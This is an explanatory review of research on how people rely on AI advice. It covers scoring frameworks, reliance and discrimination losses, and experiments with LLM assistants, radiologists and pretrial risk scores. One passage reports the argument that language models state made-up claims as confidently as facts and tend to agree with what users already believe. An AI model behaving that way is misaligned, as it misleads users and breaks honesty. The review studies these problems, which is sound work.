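Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that perfect scores are a theoretical goal, because people can't always tell which advice is wrong. A score below perfect doesn't show how much of the shortfall the user could have avoided. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, also describe a value of 1 on both scores as optimal. Their 46 participants judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The three diseases share the symptoms that participants had to go by, so even an ideal user would have made mistakes.

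Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this kind of scoring "outcome-graded". In their example, an AI gives the same recommendation for two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays the loan and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the bank was right to follow the advice for the first applicant and wrong to follow it for the second, though it had no grounds for treating them differently. Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which relying on advice is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the user. A person who is right 60% of the time and unsure of an answer is therefore sensible to accept advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even if that advice turns out to be wrong.

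What a user should expect depends on what they know. Fok and Weld point out that if users know only past accuracy, deferring to the better party can't make the pair outperform both of its members. Knowing the features of a particular case can change that. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to go wrong there.

Fok and Weld also object that outcome-graded scores can be perfect when performance is poor. They imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI's help. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but both people can always recognise when it is. Both use the advice perfectly, which raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and the other's from 50% to 55%. This objection seems weaker, since a measure of how people use advice doesn't have to measure how good they are at the task.

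### How often, and in which cases

A user can follow an aid too often, or follow it in the wrong cases, and the two faults need different remedies. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) separates them with an example of ten recommendations, seven of which are correct. A user who follows seven of the ten can be right in all ten cases, by following the seven correct recommendations and rejecting the three wrong ones, or in only four, by following all three wrong ones and rejecting three correct ones.

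The distinction matters for judging any change to an aid. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with this AI. One makes people follow 30% of its advice instead of 50%, but choose which advice to follow as well as possible. The other makes them follow 90% and choose as badly as possible. If a study measured only accuracy, the two would look equally good. Measuring only outcome-graded reliance could also mislead. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised people's scores without measurably helping them tell correct from incorrect advice.

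Schoeffer and colleagues use the AI's accuracy as the threshold between too little and too much compliance. They suggest the term over-reliance for following a larger share of the advice than is correct, since some of the advice followed must then be wrong. But the optimal user in the worked example would also count as over-reliant, because they comply in 96.5% of cases with an aid that is right in 93.3%. The AI's accuracy is the right threshold only for a user who can recognise every mistake.

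### Measuring the loss against a rational decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, judge reliance against the best decision that the available information allows, rather than in hindsight. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the user's own answer and the AI's advice, knows how likely each answer is to be right in similar cases, and chooses between the two answers. Users over-rely if they rely on the AI more than this decision-maker would, and under-rely if they rely on it less.

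Guo and colleagues then ask how much the difference costs. Their framework starts with two reference points:

- The **rational baseline** is the expected payoff from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The **rational benchmark** is the expected payoff of the rational decision-maker, who chooses anew in every case.

The difference between them is the most that combining the two sources can add. A third figure divides a user's shortfall into two parts. It is the best payoff anyone could earn by following the AI as often as the user does, but in the cases where the AI's advantage over the person is greatest.

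Suppose a user and an aid disagree in 50 cases, which fall into five recognisable groups of ten, and each correct decision earns one point. When the user follows the aid in only five cases of a group, they pick those five at random.

| Group | Cases in which the aid is right | Cases in which the user is right | Points, best policy | Points, best policy that follows the aid 40 times | Times this user follows the aid | Points this user can expect |
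|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 38 | 36 | 40 | 31 |

Always following the aid earns 30 points, the baseline. The best policy follows it only in groups A, B and C and earns 38 points, the benchmark. This policy follows the aid 30 times out of 50, so the best reliance level is 60%. Even this policy follows wrong advice six times.

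The user follows the aid 40 times, a reliance level of 80%, and so over-relies. Someone who had to follow it 40 times but chose the best cases would also follow it in group D and earn 36 points. Following too often therefore accounts for only two points of the user's seven-point shortfall from the benchmark. The other five are lost because the user overrides the aid five times in group C, where it is usually right, and follows it five times in group E, where it is usually wrong.

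Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of the gain that was available:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best payoff at the user's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = 2 ÷ 8 = 25%

discrimination loss = (best payoff at the user's reliance level − user's payoff) ÷ (benchmark − baseline) = 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%

The user beats the baseline by one point and so achieves complementary performance, but that point is only the remaining 12.5% of the possible gain.

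Judging deviations from ideal reliance by the payoff they lose keeps harmless ones from looking serious. For example, if both the user and the AI are guessing, every reliance level yields the same payoff, so a user far from some supposed ideal loses nothing.

In the worked example, two users with similar accuracy have different faults. The user with cutoffs at ±0.54 has a reliance level of 50%, when 83% would be best. But they override the aid in the disagreements where their own evidence is strongest, so nobody with the same evidence and reliance level could do better. Their whole shortfall of 2.8 percentage points is therefore reliance loss, and they should follow the aid more often. The user who overrides the aid in 35 randomly chosen disagreements has the best reliance level but is right in only 91.8% of cases. Their whole shortfall of 3.1 points is discrimination loss, so they should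 follow the aid just as often but in different cases. Each loss is more than 100% of the 1.6-point gap between the benchmark and the baseline. A user's total loss exceeds 100% of this gap whenever they do worse than the better party alone.

### What happens to earlier findings

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three well-known experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues asked people recruited online to answer multiple-choice questions from the admission test for American law schools. The researchers made the AI about as accurate as the participants so that the two could complement each other. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw an explanation of its top answer, of its top two answers, or of one or two depending on the case.

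People and AI together did better than either alone in all four conditions, but the explanations did not significantly improve their performance. The explanations raised performance when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much.

The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was optimal. But the best payoff at their actual reliance level was very close to the benchmark, so following it too often lost them little. Most of the loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases, as in the invented example. Participants gained only a small part of what was available over the baseline. Telling them to be more sceptical in general would have addressed the smaller problem, when they needed help recognising which questions the AI was likely to get wrong.

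The second experiment, by Lai and Tan, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, as Schemmer and colleagues' study did. Lai and Tan had found that people performed better and accepted more of the AI's advice when it gave them more information, and that they did best when they saw its predicted answer together with a statement of its accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people's payoff was nevertheless below the baseline in every condition, and that they would have done better by always following the AI. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker could hardly improve on its answers by also using their judgments. The experiment therefore could not show much about complementary performance, however well people used the advice.

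In this reanalysis, people who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap of influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise where the AI was better than they were. This explanation is incomplete at best, because a single figure for all reviews doesn't show which ones the AI gets wrong.

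### What the framework requires

Researchers can calculate a reliance level only if they know what the user would have decided without the aid. The methods of Guo et al. and Schemmer et al. both require the user's own judgment on every case before the advice appears. People seldom record this judgment at work, and Schoeffer et al. note that many real decisions don't include one. They also note that people who commit to an answer first may stick to it.

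The third reanalysis suggests that asking for a first judgment can change how people use advice. Fogliato and colleagues had participants predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. According to Guo and colleagues, people who judged first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. A reliance level measured this way may therefore not apply to people who see the advice immediately. Tejeda and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a statistical model that infers how people rely on an AI without asking them for a first answer.

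The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is unique. In the invented example, the groups were large enough to show how often the aid was right in each. With hotel reviews or law questions, the data contain no similar cases from which to calculate a probability. If researchers treat the data as the complete truth anyway, the rational decision-maker "knows" that the AI was right about this review and wrong about that one. This is overfitting, and it sets the benchmark too high because the benchmark again relies on hindsight. Some of the user's bad luck then looks like poor discrimination.

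Guo and colleagues used this overfitted benchmark for their main results and describe it as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they grouped similar cases, calculated the best choice for each group and checked the results on data they had set aside. They report that this confirmed their conclusions. Overfitting can only exaggerate the room for improvement, so it can't explain why they found hardly any in Lai and Tan's experiment. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, it could have made the discrimination loss look larger than it was, so the conclusion that this loss dominates depends on the check with grouped cases.

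The framework also assumes that the user picks either their own answer or the AI's, so it doesn't cover a user who estimates a price and then settles on a figure between their estimate and the AI's. It doesn't separate people who misjudge the AI from people who misjudge themselves, though both will follow advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues add that trying to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

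### What researchers measure now

Researchers still usually use outcome-graded scores. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior, not only their self-reported trust (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*). Ten used the older approach of counting how often final decisions matched correct and wrong advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The last two, which examined the "dominance" of technology over its users, assessed whether the AI's influence had made decisions better or worse.

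Most studies used several measures:

| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance (following wrong advice) | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) | 8 |
| How often people agree with the AI | 8 |
| How often people switch after seeing the advice | 8 |
| Accuracy where the first answer differed from the advice | 5 |

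More studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that past research has often examined the two separately. If a study measures only how often people follow wrong advice, any change that makes them follow less advice will look like an improvement, even if they also reject more correct advice and become less accurate.

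All three approaches in the review judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, as do Raees and Papangelis. They write that people who accept everything a highly accurate system recommends may perform better, but aren't relying on it appropriately because they are merely complying. Yet for a user who is much less sensitive than the aid, accepting almost everything is the optimal policy.

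Much of the existing data may allow a fairer comparison. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Researchers could use those answers to calculate reliance levels and estimate the two losses, if the cases are similar enough to support a benchmark.

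## When do people follow AI advice too often?

Even under the best policy, people follow some wrong advice. To show that people follow AI advice too often, researchers therefore have to establish how accurate people are without the AI, how accurate the AI is, and what people lost by following it. Several recent experiments with language models allow at least a rough version of this calculation.

Since the 1990s, psychologists have called excessive reliance on automated aids automation bias. They distinguish errors of omission, when people fail to act because the aid gave no alert, from errors of commission, when people act on a wrong recommendation. The airport screeners made errors of omission when they missed most of the bombs that their software had not flagged. The experiments with language models mostly concern errors of commission.

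### An AI that was nearly always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some participants could also see answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen details that online text hardly mentions, and the model got nearly all of them wrong.

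When no money was at stake, people without the AI were right 27.5% of the time, and people with it were right 9.2% of the time. The AI also raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

In three of the experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table covers these participants. Its last column follows from the reported rates.

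| How the advice appeared | | Right | No answer | Average result per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | Without AI | 33% | 21% | −1.3 cents |
| | With AI | 17% | 2% | −6.4 cents |
| On request, with a reminder of the stakes at every question | Without AI | 27% | 41% | −0.5 cents |
| | With AI | 16% | 8% | −6.0 cents |
| Automatically, with the same reminder | Without AI | 27% | 39% | −0.7 cents |
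| | With AI | 14% | 7% | −6.5 cents |

Access to the AI cost people five to six cents per question, or about a third of a dollar over the six questions. The study's base pay was 30 pence. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Participants didn't know that the AI was usually wrong, so its errors don't rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they do. Three newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so a person used to such models had some reason to expect help. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure, and participants who had both the AI and money at stake were 74% sure on average. Given that belief, they were right to answer, but the belief was mistaken. The experiment therefore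 measures the harm of trusting an AI outside the area where it is good. It is weaker evidence that people misused the information they had.

However, some of the compliance looks careless. When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the second of the three experiments) and were right five to seven percentage points more often, although the payoffs gave them no new information about the AI. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) similarly reported that people made fewer errors of commission with automated aids when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy.

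### An AI that was right half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) gave participants seven puzzles that each suggest a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a ChatGPT assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

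In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the assistant was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and then followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the same tempting wrong answer without it.

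People with access to the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles. That is more than people solved alone and about as many as they would have solved by copying every answer, since the assistant was right about half the time. A person who accepted every correct answer, and did as well as people without the assistant whenever it was wrong, would have solved 73%, which is 27 points more than people solved alone. That figure is an upper limit, but people gained only about five of those points, even though they could have checked some answers themselves. For example, someone told that the ball costs ten cents can check this by adding up the two prices. In Guo and colleagues' framework, the shortfall looks mainly like discrimination loss, because people followed wrong answers nearly as often as correct ones.

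In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. At a random point, participants got one puzzle without the assistant.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 88% | 92% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80% | 58% |
| Right without the assistant | 42% | 64% |
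| Right with the assistant available | 50% | 63% |

People with payment and feedback were better at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. They also became so much better at solving the puzzles alone that the assistant was no longer useful to them. They still followed more than half of its wrong answers, and so did no better with it than without it. This is the clearest case of over-compliance in these experiments, since the participants could do well on their own and had some means of finding out how poor the advice was. But they had only a handful of puzzles to learn that the assistant was wrong half the time. The experiment also can't show whether the payment or the feedback made the difference.

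### Quiz teams with two AI partners

Experts who worked with several AIs for longer did much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. For each game, a team chose two of 16 AI systems. These were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. In one part of the game, the players agreed on their own answer, then saw both AIs' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer.

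The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and picking one of the two AIs at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. The players' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have reached by picking a correct AI whenever there was one. The players may not have tried their hardest on their first answers, which earned no points, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

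Gor and colleagues report that teams missed good advice in 3.9% of cases and let bad advice mislead them in 1.7%, and conclude that under-reliance was the more common fault. The two percentages have different denominators. The 3.9% is a share of 998 cases in which the first answer was wrong and an AI offered the right one, and amounts to about 39 missed chances. The 1.7% is a share of 666 cases in which the first answer was right, or about 11 mistakes. (Together these make 1,664 cases, more than the 1,440 decisions that the paper reports, so the counts are approximate.)

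Both denominators include many easy cases. In 604 of the 666, at least one AI agreed with the team's correct answer. In 820 of the 998, the team was unsure of its answer or had none, so it had little to give up. A fairer comparison uses only the cases in which the team was confident and neither AI agreed with it. Teams then kept a wrong answer in 8.3% of 157 cases and gave up a right one in 8.9% of 56, so the two errors were about equally common in these cases.

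In 31 cases, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these cases, which make up about half of the 39 missed chances. The paper counts this as under-reliance, but these teams were also complying with wrong advice from the AI that agreed with them. Neither percentage covers teams that dropped their own answer and then picked the wrong AI.

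In another part of the game, the AIs could answer without asking anyone, and a team could mute an AI that was losing points for the team. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting. 73% of the muting decisions came later than they would have with perfect foresight. Teams muted too soon less often, but when they did, their timing was off by more, almost ten questions on average.

### Agreement, wording, workload and unfamiliar cases

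Agreement between AIs makes people more compliant. The quiz teams switched to an AI's answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed and one was right. Gor and colleagues' breakdown does not support their claim that teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong one. No team was misled in the 421 cases in which its first answer was right and the AIs agreed with each other, though the breakdown doesn't show how many of these cases had wrong AI answers. Teams abandoned a right answer 12.9% of the time in the 62 cases in which neither AI backed it, whether or not the AIs agreed with each other.

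*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) provides better evidence. Its 348 participants predicted people's incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date with advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Participants were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five AIs brought no further improvement. People relied on the AIs too much when nearly all of them agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced this overreliance.

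Some extra compliance with a unanimous panel is justified. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their shared answer to a yes-or-no question is right 93% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time, and their agreement adds no information. Tsuchiya and Baba trained all their AIs on the same 500 cases, so the AIs' errors probably overlapped in part, and the participants could not tell how much.

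The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* removed this ambiguity. Its 240 participants judged prices with an AI that used both photographs and technical specifications. The researchers selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two sources agreed, which meant that agreement was no sign of accuracy. Participants who could see that the sources agreed still followed the advice more than those who saw only the overall verdict. Seeing the sources disagree did not change participants' decisions.

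Fluent and confident wording is another plausible cause, but it has less direct support. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that language models state made-up claims as confidently as facts, use citations and structure that resemble an expert's, and tend to agree with what the user already believes. Neither the film nor the puzzle experiments varied the wording, so they can't show how much it mattered. The quiz suggests that wording may matter, because players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or closely resembled the question. Whether an answer was correct depended more on whether its explanation showed an understanding of the question, as rated by another language model.

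High workload should also raise compliance, because checking takes time, but a time limit did not raise it in one of Shaw and Nave's experiments. The 228 of 485 participants who had 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72% of wrong advice and 67% of correct advice, compared with 75% and 80% among those without a limit. They arguably should have complied more, because accuracy without the assistant fell from 47% to 33% under the time limit, while the assistant was still right half the time. With the assistant available, people under time pressure solved 39% of the puzzles, fewer than they could have solved by always copying it, if they had managed to do so in time. A deadline differs from a second task, however, and in Rein and colleagues' comparisons of older aids, the harm appeared only where people had something more important to do.

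The last condition can mislead even a user who knows the AI's exact overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of familiar cases but only 30% of unfamiliar ones, and one case in five is unfamiliar. Its overall accuracy is 78%. A user who is right 60% of the time in both kinds of case should always follow the AI if they can't tell the two kinds apart. If they can, they should follow it only in familiar cases, which raises their accuracy to 84%. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) found this kind of unevenness in a shopping task. When the language model's information was reliable, people who searched with it chose about as accurately as people who used a traditional search engine, but when it was wrong, they relied on it too much.

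### Why did the detection experiments find the opposite?

In the detection experiments, people mostly followed good aids less often than they should have. The table compares the colour-sorting task with the newer experiments. The figures for films and puzzles come from participants who received no payment or feedback.

| | Colours | Films | Puzzles | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 93% | almost never | about 50% | 59% |
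| People right alone | 84% | 28% | 46% | 43% |
| People right with the aid | 90% | 9% | 51% | 82% |
| Told the aid's accuracy? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feedback? | After every answer | None | None | During play |

The people sorting colours copied their aid too little, while the people answering film questions copied theirs too much. Both errors could come from expecting any machine to be fairly reliable and adjusting too little to the one in use. Users in Meyer and Kuchar's earlier experiments made both errors. Judging by their cutoffs, the colour sorters treated their aid as if it were right about 75% of the time, and the film participants were about 75% confident in their answers with help from an AI that was nearly always wrong. The match between the two numbers is partly luck, since one comes from a fitted model and the other from a rating scale.

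How often people follow advice also depends on what they can see of the case themselves. The colour sorters had a fairly good impression of their own on every trial. Few people remember the colour of a cartoon turtle, so the film participants had little to compare with the AI's answer. The quiz players faced both situations. When their first answer was wrong and an AI had the right one, confident teams missed the good advice 17% of the time and unsure teams 1%. When their first answer was right, confident teams gave it up 1% of the time and unsure teams 9%, though the 9% is based on only three mistakes. Confidence should have this effect under the optimal policy too, but it does harm when people are confident in cases where they shouldn't be.

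Feedback probably explains part of the quiz teams' success. They watched their AIs succeed and fail for about two hours, and their rate of picking the right AI when the two disagreed rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. The colour sorters also had feedback but still gave their aid too little weight, perhaps because a bad aid is easier to learn about than a good one. Users can recognise an aid that is wrong half the time within a few cases, but they have to follow one that is right 93% of the time through many disagreements before its advantage over them becomes obvious.

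No one has directly tested any of this with language models. Marcoccia and colleagues note that they don't know whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree if the AI were usually right. If this account is correct, people who answered the same film questions with a 93% accurate model would follow its advice too rarely.

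## What do studies of professionals at work show?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers knew the right answer to every case, and in many they had also set the payoffs. Researchers who study judges, radiologists or other doctors at work usually have neither advantage.

Often nobody knows whether a professional's judgment was correct. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, only by imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy, so a researcher can seldom check a radiologist's reading of an X-ray against anything better than other radiologists' readings.

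In other jobs, professionals can learn whether they were right only after some of their decisions. A judge who releases an arrestee without bail may later learn whether they came back to court. If the judge demands bail, nobody finds out what the arrestee would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It makes it hard to tell whether the judge should have followed an algorithm that recommended releasing some of the people the judge thought risky, because their outcomes without bail are missing.

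Professionals also have information that the aid lacks. A doctor who overrides a drug warning may know that the patient has taken the drug for years without trouble. A benchmark that leaves out such information will count sensible overrides as mistakes.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 professional radiologists on the records of 324 patients from Stanford's hospital system. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research program trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the X-ray to estimate the probability that a patient has each of several conditions. Radiologists normally also have a clinical history, with the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, so the researchers showed them the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the history, or with both.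 For each condition, the radiologists reported a probability and recommended for or against treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

Most of the radiologists read each patient's case only once. But to measure how the AI changes a radiologist's judgment, researchers need that person's judgment of the same case both with and without it. So 33 of the radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases four times, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and another 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

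The correct diagnoses were unknown, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. They counted a condition as present if the average of the panel's five probabilities was above 50%. If radiologists tend to share mistakes that the AI doesn't make, this standard makes the AI look worse than it is. But the main results held when the researchers kept only the cases in which the panel's verdict was clear.

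The researchers also had to infer the payoffs. They estimated from the follow-up recommendations that the median radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a miss. By the threshold derived earlier, such a radiologist should recommend follow-up whenever the probability of disease is above one third.

The AI agreed with the panel more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. It scored 0.85 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own judgment would have scored 0.88. As in the theoretical examples, a typical radiologist would have got most of the possible gain by copying the AI, and a little more by combining its prediction with their own judgment.

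On average, the radiologists got none of this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their agreement with the panel. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the panel by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. The AI made the radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a near-zero probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. Seeing the prediction would not have made an ideal user less accurate.

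### What the radiologists did with the prediction

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a Bayesian, who combines all the evidence by the rules of probability. They estimated from the data how likely the panel was to find a condition, given both the radiologist's own report and the AI's prediction. They then fitted this formula to the probabilities that the radiologists reported after seeing the AI:

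ln(odds with AI) = b × ln(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × ln(odds without AI)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the probability of its prediction for a patient who has the condition, divided by the probability of the same prediction for a patient who doesn't. The weights b and d are both 1 for a Bayesian, provided this strength includes only what the radiologist doesn't already know.

In the version that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight (b) of 0.26 and their own reading a weight (d) of 0.88, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. If the AI's prediction is four times as likely when the patient has the condition as when the patient doesn't, a weight of 1 would multiply the radiologist's odds by 4, but a weight of 0.26 multiplies them by only 1.4.

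The best-fitting version also assumes that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, as if it came from a separate test, although both come from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the AI puts the probability at 30% for a particular patient. For someone who knows nothing else about the patient, this prediction raises the odds of the condition almost fourfold. But a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow on the image, and puts the probability at 40%, may already have counted the same evidence. The AI's 30% might even be a reason for this radiologist to lower the estimate, but under the fitted formula they would raise it to 50%.

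The radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, their own probabilities rose on average, whereas the Bayesian's would have fallen. In 22.5% of readings, treating the two sources as independent implied a change in the wrong direction, and in those readings the AI made the radiologists less accurate. The AI improved their accuracy in the 25% of readings where the assumption implied a change in the right direction without exaggerating the evidence.

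The radiologists probably undervalued the AI less than the weight of 0.26 suggests. Part of the AI's evidence repeats what they have already seen, and even an ideal user would discount that part. When the model counts only the information the AI adds, the estimated weight is 0.53, close to the result of the colour-sorting task, where people gave the aid about half the weight they should have. But this version of the model fits the radiologists' answers worse. In it, someone who gives new information too little weight still benefits from it, so it can't explain why an uncertain AI made the radiologists less accurate.

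Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the results. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford. The participants also lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, so they weren't simply refusing to rule out a disease, perhaps for fear of being sued.

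Overall, the radiologists tended to under-comply with the AI. Telling them to trust it more would be risky, because if they kept treating its prediction as independent evidence, giving it more weight would also enlarge the changes they make in the wrong direction. These estimates describe average behaviour, and 48% of the radiologists did become more accurate with the AI.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores

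At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge can release an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment rates the risks that the arrestee will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses the arrestee's age and nine facts about their criminal history. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

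Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial that randomised whether the judge saw the assessment. The table covers 1,891 first arrests. The researchers could work out the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge didn't see it.

| | Judge didn't see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
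| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Only the assessment chose cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Share of decisions that matched | 70% | 76% |

Most of the judges' 76% compliance rate reflects agreement that would have occurred anyway, because their decisions matched the assessment's recommendation in 70% of cases when they did not see it. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. If it never drove a judge away from its recommendation, judges switched to that recommendation in about 20% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, and this share is their reliance level.

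Whether that is too low depends on how often the judges would have been wrong, which is hard to measure because of the missing outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or can demand cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. The records show only the first kind.

The two groups can still be compared because arrestees were randomly assigned to them, so about the same share of each group would have behaved well on a signature bond. Each of these people either got a signature bond and behaved well, which the records show, or faced an unnecessary demand for bail. If the share who got a signature bond and behaved well is ten percentage points lower in one group, the share who faced an unnecessary demand for bail must be about ten points higher in that group.

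Suppose that each group contains 1,000 people. Judges without the assessment give signature bonds to 700, of whom 560 behave well and 140 don't. Judges with the assessment give them to 680, of whom 550 behave well and 130 don't. The assessment prevented ten mistaken releases and caused ten unnecessary demands for bail, so the total number of mistakes is unchanged. We can conclude this without knowing how many of the people asked for bail would have behaved well on a signature bond. The method assumes that the assessment affects arrestees only through the judge's decision, which would be false if, for example, a judge told them their score and this changed how they behaved.

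In the real trial, the assessment had no statistically significant effect on the judges' mistakes. The researchers also estimated how the algorithm would have done on its own. They could calculate only a range, because the outcome without bail is unknown in cases where the judge demanded bail and the algorithm would not have. Even so, the algorithm would clearly have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judges. It recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, while judges who hadn't seen the assessment demanded it in 25%.

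### When should a judge follow the score?

In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) estimated a policy for when a judge should simply adopt the recommendation. They considered rules based on the three risk ratings, took new crimes as the outcome and treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Under the best rule, the judge adopts the recommendation only if the arrestee has fairly high ratings for missing court and for new crime and is flagged for violence, and decides alone in all other cases, which are the vast majority.

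This rule would reduce the mistake rate by 0.4 percentage points compared with never following the assessment, on the least favourable assumption about the missing outcomes. The best reliance level under this rule is therefore close to zero, and the best compliance rate is close to the 70% at which judges and the algorithm agree anyway.

This estimate is cautious because the rule starts from the judge's own decision and adopts the algorithm's only if that would reduce mistakes even in the worst case. It may therefore reject some recommendations worth following. The rule also considers only adopting the recommendation or ignoring it, and a judge who weighed the score alongside other evidence might benefit more from it. The data were interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

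The answer also depends on how bad an unnecessary demand for bail is compared with a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the data favour judges deciding alone over the algorithm deciding alone if the unnecessary demand is at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times. Below these thresholds, the data don't settle which is better. Even a perfect prediction that someone on a signature bond would miss court or commit a violent crime doesn't show that cash bail would have prevented it.

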